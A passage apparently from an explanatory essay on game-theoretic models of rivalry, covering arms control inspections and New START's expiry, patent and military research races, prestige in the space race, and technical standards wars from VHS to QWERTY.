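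Coe and Vaynman prove that without this side effect, some imperfect level of inspection would always make a deal possible, no matter how tempting cheating is. They conclude that arms control is rare because the side effect is often severe. The model also makes directional predictions, such as that warships should be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar importance, because warships are large and look nothing like civilian equipment.

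The years between the world wars fit this well. The great powers limited their battleships without any inspections, since nobody could hide a ship that took years to build, and the limits restrained naval competition until the mid-1930s. They never agreed to limit armies or aircraft, which a country could expand quickly using conscripts and civilian factories. Those limits would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would expose its low stocks of war material, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

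The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 tests the opposite case, in which a new kind of inspection reveals less. It eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles, whose mobile launchers satellites could lose track of. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The final treaty let American inspectors monitor the gate of one Soviet missile plant with a sensor that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

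Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a cruise missile that the treaty banned, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. This is roughly what repeated-game models predict when violations are hard to detect, though relations had also worsened for other reasons.

Coe and Vaynman used officials' statements to judge how dangerous each government thought inspections were, but they already knew how each case had turned out, so their explanation is well documented but fitted to the outcomes. In the INF case, Mikhail Gorbachev's wish for better relations could have produced both the milder view of inspections and the treaty. The arms races they study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but fear of inspectors did not necessarily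 cause all of that spending. The Biological Weapons Convention also fits their model poorly, because the model predicts that governments will not make a deal they can't monitor.

### A rival that expects to win

Hawks doubt that the Prisoner's Dilemma describes the rival. In 2000 the political scientist Andrew Kydd published a formal model of this view. In his model, states choose how much to arm and then whether to attack, so arms affect what a state can take by force. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma leaves out attack and counts only the yearly cost of an arms race.

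The hawkish view is easy to express in the repeated game. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both sides prefer mutual restraint to an arms race. But if one side expects to win the race, its *P* might be 3.5 and its *R* only 3. Then (T − R)/(T − P) is 2/1.5, or 1.33. A discount factor can't exceed 1, so the agreement would fail even with patient rivals and perfect inspection. The hawks' remedy is to convince the rival that it would lose the race, which lowers its *P*. They credit the INF Treaty to the American missiles that NATO began deploying in Europe in 1983, before Moscow agreed to give up its own. The treaty's success therefore supports both this argument and Coe and Vaynman's.

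Coe and Vaynman have a good reply, that a state expecting to win should still prefer to get its advantage without paying for the race. Suppose racing would give the stronger side 3.5 and the weaker side 0.5, while restraint would produce 6 in total. Both would do better under limits that gave them 4 and 2. The hawks are right that no agreement can work only if something rules out such unequal deals, for instance if the weaker side can't admit at home that it is weaker.

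A more practical hawkish complaint is that governments do not punish the cheating they find. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If so, *k* should be the time until a response, not until discovery. In 1983, American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow it. The United States protested but stayed in the treaty. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar, so protest without punishment eventually worked in that case.

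### What happened after New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. Both knew that it would end in February 2026 at the latest. In September 2025 President Putin proposed that both keep to the main limits for another year, according to the Quincy Institute. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the treaty expired on 5 February without an American response. The same day, President Trump called for "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead.

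Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Talks on a replacement for New START had still not begun in late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They gave no date for it and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

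Restraint may nevertheless have continued after the treaty ended. *The 700 Club* (Lewis, 2026) reports that Russia still says it will observe the limits as long as the United States does, and that Washington has never formally answered. Lewis thinks both countries have fewer than 700 launchers, but the last figures they exchanged are from September 2022, when the United States had 659 and Russia had 540.

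The unravelling argument predicts that both sides would have started racing well before 2026. They did not, probably because the rivalry was going to continue after the treaty and each side would still be able to respond to the other. In the repeated game, signing a treaty does not by itself enforce its limits, so informal limits can last as long as each side can monitor the other. Satellites can count launchers but not the warheads inside a missile, and Putin's offer did not include a return to inspections, as CSIS's *Three Truths About the End of New START* points out.

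The model therefore implies that restraint on launchers should outlast restraint on warheads. This is a real prediction because the outcome is still unknown, but not a very demanding one. Adding warheads to existing missiles is also quicker than building new launchers, so a government with no interest in cooperation would probably add warheads first too. Staying below 700 launchers isn't strong evidence of cooperation either, because CSIS thinks practical difficulties make a massive Russian expansion of launchers unlikely.

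The stated American reason for letting the treaty lapse does not fit a two-player game, because the American payoff from mutual restraint with Russia now depends on what China builds. RFE/RL reported that the State Department's Thomas DiNanno called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate" when the United States faces several. China has consistently rejected three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller.

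### Kennedy's warning about nuclear spread

In March 1963 President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed nations. Four countries had nuclear weapons then, and nine have them today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and gave them up.

Kennedy was arguing for a test ban and warning of what could happen if policy failed. His warning and others like it may have helped to prevent what they described, so the low number of nuclear states does not simply mean that his forecast failed. His figure also did not come from a game-theoretic equilibrium.

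Some explanations of the gap come from formal models. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons and accepted international inspections of their civilian nuclear plants. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this may have been feasible because plants that make bomb material are usually large and few, and often hold few other military secrets. An outside inspectorate can also, in principle, report only whether a state is complying. In a model by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, which Coe and Vaynman build on, a state that can see a rival arming can threaten punishment that is sure to follow, so the rival has no reason to arm.

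Other explanations do not come from formal models. The United States protected allies such as West Germany and Japan, and in the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop work that could have led to a bomb. Many governments found nuclear weapons too expensive or thought them shameful. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, sees superpower arms control partly as a way to contain challenges to American and Soviet dominance, which would give both a reason to keep other countries from getting the bomb. A modeller can restate some of this as payoffs afterwards, for instance by lowering an ally's *T* to reflect American protection, but the explanation still comes from the history.

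Four of today's nine nuclear states are outside the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed. North Korea joined, then expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, which is the open form of cheating in Coe and Vaynman's model. A selection effect makes the treaty's record look better than it is. Governments determined to have the bomb tended to stay out, and many that signed had little wish for one, so their compliance is weak evidence that inspections would have stopped them.

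## Research races between firms and between states

Richardson's equations and the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma treat arms as a quantity that a state can raise or lower. In a research race, competitors try to be the first to produce something new, such as a drug or a missile. Economists began modelling these races in the late 1970s to study patents, and political scientists later adapted the models to weapons. Some of the models predict that a competitor that falls behind will give up, while others predict that it will work harder.

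### Spending against a rival

Loury (1979), in *Market structure and innovation*, assumed that the amount each firm spends at the start sets its rate of discovery, meaning its chance of success per year. A firm's chance of finishing first is its own rate divided by the sum of all the firms' rates.

Suppose two firms compete for a patent worth $80 million. Each firm's rate is proportional to its spending, and both are patient enough to ignore delay. In millions of dollars, a firm that spends *x* against a rival's *y* expects

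80x/(x + y) − x

If both firms spend 20, each wins half the time and has an expected profit of 20. If one firm raised its spending to 25, its expected profit would fall to 19.4, and if it cut its spending to 15, its expected profit would fall to 19.3, so both spending 20 is an equilibrium. Together they spend 40, half the value of the patent, although they could have spent very little if they had cooperated and waited. If a third firm enters, each firm's equilibrium spending falls to 17.8.

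Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*, showed that some of Loury's conclusions depend on how firms pay. In their version, as Reinganum (1989) explains in *The Timing Of Innovation*, a firm pays continuously until someone succeeds. Suppose that a rate of *h* costs 100h² million dollars a year and that firms discount the future at 10 per cent. If the rivals' combined rate is *H*, the race is worth this much to a firm:

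(80h − 100h²)/(h + H + 0.1)

A lone firm does best with a rate of 0.2, which costs $4 million a year and gives it about an 18 per cent chance of success in the first year. With one rival, each firm chooses about 0.29 and pays $8.5 million a year. With two rivals, each chooses about 0.33 and pays $10.8 million. A rival makes delay more dangerous and shortens the time a firm expects to pay. So a third firm makes the other two spend less if they pay in advance and more if they pay as they go. Real projects involve both kinds of payment, so even the direction of the effect is hard to predict.

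In both models, past work doesn't bring a firm any closer to the discovery. A firm that has failed for five years is in the same position as one that started yesterday, so no firm can be ahead.

### Why a follower might give up

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, argued that a contest in which nobody can pull ahead isn't really a race. In their first model, a firm's chance of discovery grows with its experience. Research is profitable for a single firm, but two firms would lose money if they continued to the end.

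Suppose a firm needs about three years of experience before it is worth racing a rival to the end. The firm that started a month earlier reaches that point first and will not quit after that. The follower can foresee this and knows it can never become the favourite, so it drops out at the beginning, even if its chance of making the discovery first is almost as good as the leader's.

The follower may stay in the race if it can overtake the leader. Overtaking is possible when the research has two stages and the follower may be lucky in the first, or when firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay. Firms then compete hard while they are nearly level, and one drops out only when it is far enough behind. As the delay shrinks towards zero, the follower again gives up at once.

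Christopher Harris and John Vickers extended the idea in 1987 to a race with many steps, in which luck affects progress and each firm adjusts its effort to the gap between them. In their model the leader works harder than the follower, and effort peaks when the two are level.

Part of the reason is that steps near the end are worth more. In the example with yearly costs, a lone firm one step from the patent has a project worth $40 million, and completing that step adds another $40 million. If the same firm needed two such steps, its project would be worth only about $15 million at the start, and completing the first step would add about $25 million. So it would choose a rate of 0.12 for the first step and 0.2 for the second. A leader is closer to the end than its follower, so it works harder and tends to pull further ahead.

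### Why a follower might speed up

Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, thought that real laggards often work harder to catch up. In 2000 the start-up Transmeta unveiled a chip that used very little power, and Intel promised to match it the following year. After the company Celera challenged the public Human Genome Project in 1998, the project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003. The genome case is less clear than Doraszelski suggests, because the project was ahead when it sped up, and Harris and Vickers would also predict that a leader works harder as its rival closes in.

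In Doraszelski's model, a firm's rate of discovery is

λu + γz^ψ

Here *u* is the firm's current effort and *z* is the knowledge it has built up. The constants λ and γ set how much each matters, and ψ determines whether each addition to knowledge is more or less useful than the last. Knowledge grows with effort and can fade, for instance when staff leave.

With the costs Doraszelski uses, a firm's best effort is λ(P − V) plus the value of the knowledge that the effort adds, where P is the value of winning and V is what the race is already worth to the firm. If the patent is worth 100 and the race is worth 70 to the leader and 30 to the follower, an immediate win would gain the leader 30 and the follower 70. The leader may well win anyway with the knowledge it already has, so it can reduce its effort. A leader in the Harris and Vickers model can't ease off in this way, because work on a step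 adds no lasting knowledge until the step is complete.

The value of added knowledge has no simple formula, so Doraszelski solved the model numerically. The follower outspends the leader if additional knowledge stays equally useful or becomes less useful as a firm accumulates it. If additional knowledge becomes more useful, the follower spends less than the leader until it has learned enough, then spends more.

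| Model | Who works harder? | When is total effort highest? |
|---|---|---|
| Loury; Lee and Wilde | Neither, since nobody can be ahead | Effort does not change |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | The leader, once the gap is large enough | When firms are nearly level |
| Harris and Vickers | The leader | When firms are level |
| Doraszelski, knowledge equally or less useful as it grows | The follower | When firms are unequal |
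| Doraszelski, knowledge more useful as it grows | The leader at first, then the follower | When firms are level |

To predict a particular race, a forecaster therefore has to know how useful additional knowledge is at each stage, which outsiders can rarely measure. Without this information, a forecaster can find a model to fit either kind of behaviour.

### What firms did

*Racing To Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) used internal data on individual research programmes from ten large drug companies to test the claim that a winner-takes-all race is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which every firm spends too much. If firms were matching each other's spending, their investments should have moved together even after allowing for events that affected all of them, such as a scientific advance. Cockburn and Henderson found only a weak correlation.

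They also found that a company's research was more productive when its rivals' research was going well. The companies seem to have learned from their rivals' successes, whereas in a pure race a rival's success uses up an opportunity. This undermines the assumption behind the extreme predictions, that the loser gets nothing. In Doraszelski's model, effort falls as imitation becomes more valuable, and if copying is free, each firm would rather let the other do the research.

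Cockburn and Henderson cautioned that their results do not rule out strategic behaviour, since almost any pattern of spending can be an equilibrium in some model. They studied only large companies, so they may have missed how those companies and small newcomers reacted to each other.

Races are hard to study from the outside because the loser usually gets no patent. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, identified races from claims that the US patent office rejected. The office normally keeps an application secret for 18 months, so two firms can apply to patent the same invention while each believes it is first. The examiner then rejects the later firm's overlapping claims and cites the earlier application. Thompson and Kuhn looked for rejections where the two applications were filed at nearly the same time, and concluded that 10 to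 11 per cent of patents were in a race.

This is good evidence against the prediction that followers always quit at the start. But the method can't detect a race in which one firm quit early, so it can't show how often followers give up, and its results are biased in favour of models with long races. Two firms can also arrive at the same idea without knowing about each other, so neither is reacting to a rival. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed patent papers for the telephone on 14 February 1876, but the shared date alone does not show that either was watching the other.

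Thompson and Kuhn also found that winners were 11 per cent more likely than losers to do related research afterwards, and did 14 per cent more of it. They found no effect on a firm's overall research spending or profits, because the largest firms win and lose many races in roughly equal numbers. Losing one race is much less serious to these firms than the models assume.

Schroth and Szalay (2010), in *Cash Breeds Success*, tested whether having more cash helps a firm win a patent race. In their model, a firm that borrows for research has to promise part of its future profit to the investor, so it has less reason to work hard. A firm with more cash should therefore win more often, and a firm with richer rivals less often. Both predictions held on average in data combining American drug patents awarded from 1975 to 1999 with the companies' accounts.

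The finding about rivals adds little to the finding about a firm's own cash, though. The firms' chances of winning a given patent add up to 100 per cent, so if cash raises one firm's chance, it must lower the others' combined chance. Schroth and Szalay also had to infer which firms were racing, partly by assuming, as their model predicts, that firms with poor prospects drop out. They controlled for technological leadership and past success in winning patents, but some firms may still have had more cash because they had good researchers. The study gives clearer evidence that resources are correlated with winning than that firms react to each other.

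The best field evidence for catching up comes from Josh Lerner's 1997 study of disk drives. Schroth and Szalay report that it found companies with the most advanced drives were less likely than laggards to improve them between 1971 and 1988. However, any firm that improved its product could profit, so this was not a winner-takes-all contest. Leaders may also have had less to gain, since a better drive would partly replace their own sales.

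In a laboratory, experimenters can control the prize and each player's position. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) had 36 people play a version of the Harris and Vickers race. Level players invested more near the end, as predicted, but players generally invested more as they progressed. Leaders invested more than followers only when the follower was far behind, and races did not turn into monopolies as the gap widened. Zizzo concluded that the theory had only limited support.

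A newer experiment gave a result closer to the theory. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had pairs of players build up knowledge until one reached a target. Players who were tied invested the most, followed by leaders and then followers. Followers did not speed up as they do in most versions of Doraszelski's model, but this does not refute his model, which has no fixed target and in which more knowledge makes a discovery more likely. In both experiments followers kept investing, which the extreme model rules out.

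### Missiles and missile defence

A state that is behind in a research race has more reason to continue than a firm in the same position. The firm may get nothing if it loses a patent race, but a long-range missile is useful even to the second country to build one.

Koubi's *Military Technology Races* (1999) models the American and Soviet race to develop missiles and missile defences. By an estimate she cites, the two countries accounted for about half of the world's military spending in the early 1980s and about 80 per cent of its military research spending. Her model predicts that American programmes speed up when the United States seems to be falling behind or losing its lead, and slow down when it surges ahead. She found that the history of the programmes closely matched this prediction.

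Koubi already knew that history when she built the model, so the match is a fitted explanation. Her earlier paper, *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements* (1998), shows how much freedom a modeller had. In that model, the leader outspends the laggard and countries spend most when they are level. Both models imply that the United States should speed up as the Soviet Union catches up and slow down as its own lead grows. They differ only when the United States is clearly behind. The later model then has it working harder than at parity, and the earlier one less hard. Long periods in which the United States was clearly behind in missile technology are hard to find, so most of the record can't be used to choose between the two models.

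A surge in American effort while the country felt safely ahead would count against the prediction. But the result depends on who judges the country's position. In mid-1961, for example, the United States was behind according to the inflated forecast of 1957 but ahead according to the actual number of missiles. A scholar who can choose between those measures for each episode is more likely to find that the prediction fits.

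A simpler rule would be that research spending follows the defence budget. By Koubi's figures, American military research spending rose from $21 billion to $42 billion between 1981 and 1987, while the whole defence budget rose by 38 per cent. If research had kept its share of the budget, it would have reached about $29 billion. The rule therefore predicts the right direction and accounts for almost two-fifths of the increase, and a technology race could explain the rest. Missile defence is harder to interpret because the 1972 treaty restricted it, so a slower American programme after that date doesn't show that the United States felt ahead.

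The match between model and behaviour is weakest on the reasons for speeding up. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, President Eisenhower asked Congress for another $1.3 billion to accelerate missile programmes. Koubi's model gets the direction of spending right in this case but mostly misses the motive, since Eisenhower said that two-thirds of the money was "more to stabilize public opinion than to meet the real need for acceleration".

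### Racing for prestige

Eisenhower's remark comes from *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition* (Barnhart, 2022), which argues that scholars have wrongly treated the space race as an ordinary arms race. Barnhart defines prestige as a belief about other people's beliefs. A country has prestige if everyone thinks that everyone thinks it has some admired quality.

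Prestige requires an achievement to be public, whereas a weapon can make a country safer even if it is secret. Barnhart therefore expects states that race for prestige to choose projects that are rare, highly visible and easy for non-experts to understand. Barnhart also expects the leading state to respond late and then spend too much. It is content with its position and does not want to pay for displays until a rival of nearly equal rank challenges it in a field on which its reputation depends.

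Two Soviet announcements in 1957 allow a rough comparison between the two motives. Thirty-eight days before Sputnik, the Soviet Union announced that it had a missile that could reach any part of the globe. The missile mattered far more to American security than Sputnik did, but the world's press paid the announcement relatively little attention. Sputnik, which carried a simple radio transmitter with a three-week battery, caused an uproar. The comparison favours Barnhart, but not decisively. Sputnik may have convinced people that the missile claim was true, and the United States was already working hard on its own long-range missiles, so the missile announcement gave it less to react to.

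American leaders' private statements are more persuasive. Eisenhower's advisers told him that Sputnik revealed nothing new about Soviet military strength. Eisenhower could have had a satellite in orbit as early as 1956 by using an army missile, but he chose a slower scientific programme. He saw an advantage in the Soviet launch, since it set a precedent for satellites to fly over other countries, which the United States wanted for its spy satellites. A government concerned only with security would have had little reason to start a space race then.

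Eisenhower at first tried to avoid a space race and suggested competing on the strength of the American economy instead. He gave way under pressure from the press and from Democrats in Congress who saw a campaign issue for 1960. By the election, the United States had launched more satellites, and more sophisticated ones, than the Soviet Union, but foreign opinion had not yet changed to reflect this. In April 1961, the Soviet Union sent the first human into space.

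The following month Kennedy committed the United States to landing people on the Moon. McNamara had advised him that major achievements in space brought prestige even if their scientific, commercial or military value was marginal. Kennedy later told the head of NASA, "I am not that interested in space", and said that only beating the Russians could justify the cost. Spending on space and technology peaked at more than 4 per cent of the federal budget. Koubi's model can explain why the United States worked harder when it fell behind in crewed flight, but a security motive doesn't explain why it paid for a Moon landing.

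Barnhart's account is not a formal model, and she tested it mainly on a case that historians already regarded as a contest for prestige. She also leaves out the Soviet side, whose first move, Sputnik, fits the theory less well. The push for Sputnik came mostly from the engineer Sergei Korolev and his team, and Khrushchev had expected "just another Korolev rocket launch". Military power itself brings prestige, so in most arms races the pursuit of one would be much harder to separate from the pursuit of the other than it was in space.

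The central idea has one success in forecasts made before the event. In 1946 RAND predicted that an American satellite would probably have repercussions comparable to the explosion of the atomic bomb, and in 1955 the CIA wrote that the first country to launch a satellite would gain "incalculable prestige". Neither forecast came from a game-theoretic model. Barnhart made a conditional prediction in 2022, when she saw no government-led American race with China over artificial intelligence. She suggested that one thing missing was a Chinese success as visible and easy to understand as Sputnik, and that after such a shock American policymakers would be drawn to dramatic projects whether or not they had military value.

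## Contests over technical standards

A firm can win a research race and still lose the market if customers adopt a rival's version. This risk is greater when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, which economists call a network effect. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) describes three sources of this effect. A telephone is useful only if other people have telephones. A computer that many people own attracts more software, so its buyers help each other indirectly. More mechanics know how to repair a popular car. In each case the benefit depends on how many users have products that work together, so firms fight over technical standards such as the shape of a plug or the format of a tape.

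### How a market tips

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modelled buyers who arrive one at a time and choose permanently between two technologies, A and B. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B. Suppose that this preference is worth 10 and that each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. For a buyer who prefers A, the two are worth:

A: 10 + (number of A adopters)

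B: (number of B adopters)

This buyer chooses B only if B is more than 10 adopters ahead. At first everyone follows their own taste, so the gap between A and B moves up or down by one at random, like a running count of heads minus tails. Eventually one technology leads by 11. The market has then tipped, because even buyers who prefer the other technology choose the leader, and the lead can only grow.

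With these numbers, the market takes an average of 121 (11²) adoptions to tip. Until then, a technology that is *d* adopters ahead has a (11 + d)/22 chance of winning, which is 50 per cent at the start and 73 per cent with a lead of 5. If the preference is worth 20 instead of 10, the average wait rises to 441 adoptions. The model therefore predicts longer contests where tastes are strong compared with the network effect. If extra adopters eventually stop adding value, the two technologies may share the market permanently.

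An observer who knows every buyer's preferences, but not the order in which buyers will arrive, can predict that one technology will take the whole market but not which one. That order depends on what Arthur calls "historical small events". The observer can still give odds. If supporters of technology A value their preference at 20 and supporters of technology B value theirs at 10, A wins 66 per cent of the time.

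The winner may also be the worse technology. Suppose all buyers have the same tastes, A is worth 10 plus 1 for each earlier buyer who chose A, and B is worth 5 plus 2 for each earlier buyer who chose B. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever chooses B. The twentieth buyer gets 29 from A but would have got 43 from B if the other 19 had chosen it. A government could have prevented this by paying the first three buyers just over 5, 3 and 1 to choose B. The fourth buyer would then have chosen B without a subsidy, because B would be worth 11 and A only 10. After 19 adoptions of A, the government would have to pay the next buyer more than 24 to choose B, and then subsidise a dozen more.

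The buyers in this model can't delay their purchases and don't consider what later buyers will do, and nobody owns either technology or can cut its price. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), adds that expectations about later choices can make lock-in worse.

### Expectations and bargaining

Expectations are central for Katz and Shapiro. In their model, buyers guess how many people will use each product, firms decide how much to sell, and in equilibrium the guesses turn out to be right. Suppose two firms with no production costs sell similar products. The keenest buyer would pay 10 for a product that nobody else used, and a network of *y* users adds 5.5√y to what any buyer would pay. If the firms sell *z* units in total, a firm with an expected network of *y* can charge

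10 + 5.5√y − z

If the products are incompatible and buyers expect firm 1 to have all the customers, firm 1 sells 16 units at a price of 16, and firm 2 can't sell anything, even at a price of zero. But if buyers expect the firms to be equally popular, the two firms share the market.

| Products and expectations | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatible, firm 1 expected to dominate | 256 | 0 | 128 |
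| Incompatible, equal shares expected | 77 | 77 | 153 |
| Compatible | 156 | 156 | 313 |

In the example, compatibility is best for buyers and for the two firms together, but a firm that expects to dominate loses 100 by agreeing to it. If firm 1 expects to dominate, firm 2 could persuade it to agree by paying it 120, which would leave both better off than if firm 1 dominated. If the firms expect equal shares, both gain from compatibility without any payment. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to resist compatibility, while weak firms tend to favour it, sometimes even when it makes society worse off.

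Firms that agree to have one standard may still disagree about whose to adopt. Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, compared a committee, in which firms negotiate before committing themselves, with a market, in which one firm commits and hopes that others follow. They found that the committee is slower but more likely to produce a common standard, and that it does better overall even when speed is valuable. Letting firms also act on their own while the committee negotiates improves the result further.

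The committee resembles a drawn-out game of Chicken, since each firm insists on its own standard until one gives way. Suppose that winning is worth $12 million more than losing, and that each month without a standard costs each of two firms $1 million. In the random-choice equilibrium, each firm gives way at a rate of one-twelfth per month, so the average wait is six months. If winning is worth $24 million more, the average wait is a year. On average, the delay costs each firm as much as it could expect to gain by holding out. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, show that delay can select the better technology if its sponsor holds out longer, but that choosing at random immediately is sometimes better.

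Users can wait too long as well. Suppose a user gets a payoff of 3 from a new standard if others switch too, 0 if it switches alone, and 2 from staying with the old one. It will switch only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the others will. This is a Stag Hunt, and everyone may stay with the old standard even though all would prefer the new one.

### Video recorders and high-definition discs

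Sony introduced its Betamax video recorder in 1975, and its rival JVC brought out the incompatible VHS in 1976. Betamax accounted for most production until 1977, but VHS overtook it in 1978 and had about 80 per cent of production by 1984. Betamax sales kept growing for years after it fell behind, so the market took most of a decade to settle on VHS.

The adoption model correctly implies that one format would win. It is less successful at explaining which one, since Betamax had an early lead and lost it. Nobody had measured the threshold beforehand, so the explanation that Betamax's lead was still below it would fit any result. What the firms did also mattered more than the order in which buyers arrived. *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992) attributes much of the bandwagon to the VHS producers. JVC won the support of its parent company,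 Matsushita, and of most other distributors, which made VHS recorders easier to find and probably made buyers expect VHS to win.

Ohashi (2003), in *The Role of Network Effects in the US VCR Market, 1978–1986*, estimated the network effect's contribution and found it significant. He also calculated that Betamax would probably have dominated the American market in 1985 if Sony had been aggressive early on. This supports the claim that a push works best before the market tips. But the alternative history comes from an estimated model, so it can't be independent evidence for the theory.

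The market for high-definition discs tipped toward one format much faster. Toshiba launched HD DVD in the spring of 2006, a few months before the first players for the Sony-backed Blu-ray format. Wiglaf Journal's *Sony's Blu-ray Triumphs over Toshiba's HD-DVD* suggests that Toshiba could move first because its format used more standard technology. Sony then put a Blu-ray drive in every PlayStation 3, which went on sale that November. In 2007, Blu-ray discs outsold HD DVDs in the United States by about two to one.

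On 4 January 2008, Warner Bros. said it would stop releasing films on HD DVD at the end of May. Toshiba abandoned the format on 19 February, after retailers had begun to drop it but more than three months before Warner's releases were due to end. The supply of films had barely changed, so the collapse came from expectations, as Katz and Shapiro's model would suggest.

Predicting the winner from the number of machines sold required deciding which machines to count. Toshiba had sold about a million HD DVD players worldwide by the end of the format war, and HD DVD led among stand-alone players in the United States for much of 2007. Sony had sold about ten million PlayStation 3 consoles, but many of their owners had bought them for games, so a forecaster would have needed to know how many would also buy films on Blu-ray.

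The same companies had avoided a format war a decade earlier. In 1995 Sony and Toshiba led rival camps with incompatible designs for the DVD, and under pressure from computer makers they agreed on one. They held talks again in 2005 but failed to agree. The models allow both outcomes and do not predict which one two evenly matched camps will reach. Famous standards wars are the cases in which negotiation failed or never took place, so a sample made up of them exaggerates how often rivals fight.

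A standard might have won on price or quality even without network effects, so its dominance of a market doesn't prove tipping. *Tipping and Concentration in Markets with Indirect Network Effects* proposes a more demanding test, which compares the market's actual concentration with what a model predicts for the same market without network effects.

### The modems that did not converge

Two incompatible kinds of modem went on sale in 1997, both able to receive data over a telephone line at up to 56 kilobits per second. A customer's modem ran at a slower speed unless the internet provider had installed matching equipment. This looks like an ideal case for tipping, and people in the industry expected providers to settle on one of the two.

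Augereau, Greenstein and Rysman (2006), in *Coordination versus differentiation in a standards war*, found that a provider was less likely to adopt a modem technology the more of its competitors had adopted it. Suppose a town has two providers and 100 customers with fast modems, 50 of each kind. If both providers install the same equipment, they compete for the same 50 customers and neither offers the other 50 full speed. If they install different equipment, each can offer 50 customers a speed that its rival can't. The providers were better off splitting, although a single standard would have been simpler for modem buyers.

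*Coordination costs and standard setting*, another study of the episode, calls the usual model of a standards war misleading for this case. A game in which rivals want to differ easily predicts the split, but an analyst would have had to choose that game in advance. The industry expected convergence, so the wrong game would have seemed a natural choice. The split ended in February 1998, when the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, agreed on a common standard. Farrell and Saloner would have expected a committee to settle the matter after the market had failed to.

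### Delay in internet committees

The best statistical test in this literature concerns delays at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the technical standards the internet runs on. Its committees approve a proposal only after reaching "rough consensus". Its early members were mostly academics and government researchers. As the internet became a business, the share of participants from companies rose from about 50 per cent in 1993 to over 80 per cent in 2001, and standards took longer to agree.

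Simcoe (2010) asked in *Standard Setting Committees* whether commercial stakes had caused the slowdown. In his model, each member of a committee sponsors a design, and designs improve while the committee deliberates, so some delay is useful. Delay becomes excessive when winning brings private benefits and the winner can't easily compensate the losers. The model predicts longer delays when winning is worth more, and shorter ones when members lose little by conceding.

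He measured commercial interest by the share of company addresses on each committee's mailing list, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Simply comparing commercial interest with delay could mislead, because commercially important technology may also be more complicated. But the task force also publishes documents that it does not endorse as standards. These go through the same procedure, often in the same committee, but nobody has much reason to fight over them. If complexity alone caused the delay, delays should have risen with commercial interest equally for both kinds of document.

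Each additional percentage point of company participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, beyond its effect on the other documents. Participation rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which implies an extra 234 days, or nearly eight months. On average, a standard took 774 days and the other documents took 595. Proposals from academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer than others, which Simcoe interprets as a sign that these authors were less able or less willing to make concessions.

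A proposal that met fierce resistance could be republished as an ordinary document, which would move it into the control group and weaken the comparison. To reduce this problem, he used the number of words such as "must" and "should" in the first draft as a sign of whether its authors were aiming for a standard. He also could not observe how good the finished standards were, so some of the eight months may have been spent improving the technology.

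The result is still good evidence for the theory. Farrell and Saloner described committee delay as a contest of endurance in 1988, before any of these proposals existed, and higher stakes lengthen such a contest. People with committee experience might have predicted the direction of the result without a model, but the comparison with documents that nobody needed to fight over is harder to explain just by saying that committees are busy.

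### Did the market choose the wrong keyboard?

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes arranged the keys in 1873 so that his machine's typing bars would jam less often. Employers bought the machines, typists learned the layout, and other manufacturers copied it. In 1932 August Dvorak invented a layout that he said was much faster, but few people adopted it.

Arthur called QWERTY "manifestly inefficient" and cited a report that Dvorak's layout was 35 per cent faster. The economic historian Paul David made the case famous in a 1985 essay, *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. He reported that in US Navy experiments, switching to Dvorak's layout had repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work. If so, the market had kept QWERTY for decades when it could have been replaced cheaply.

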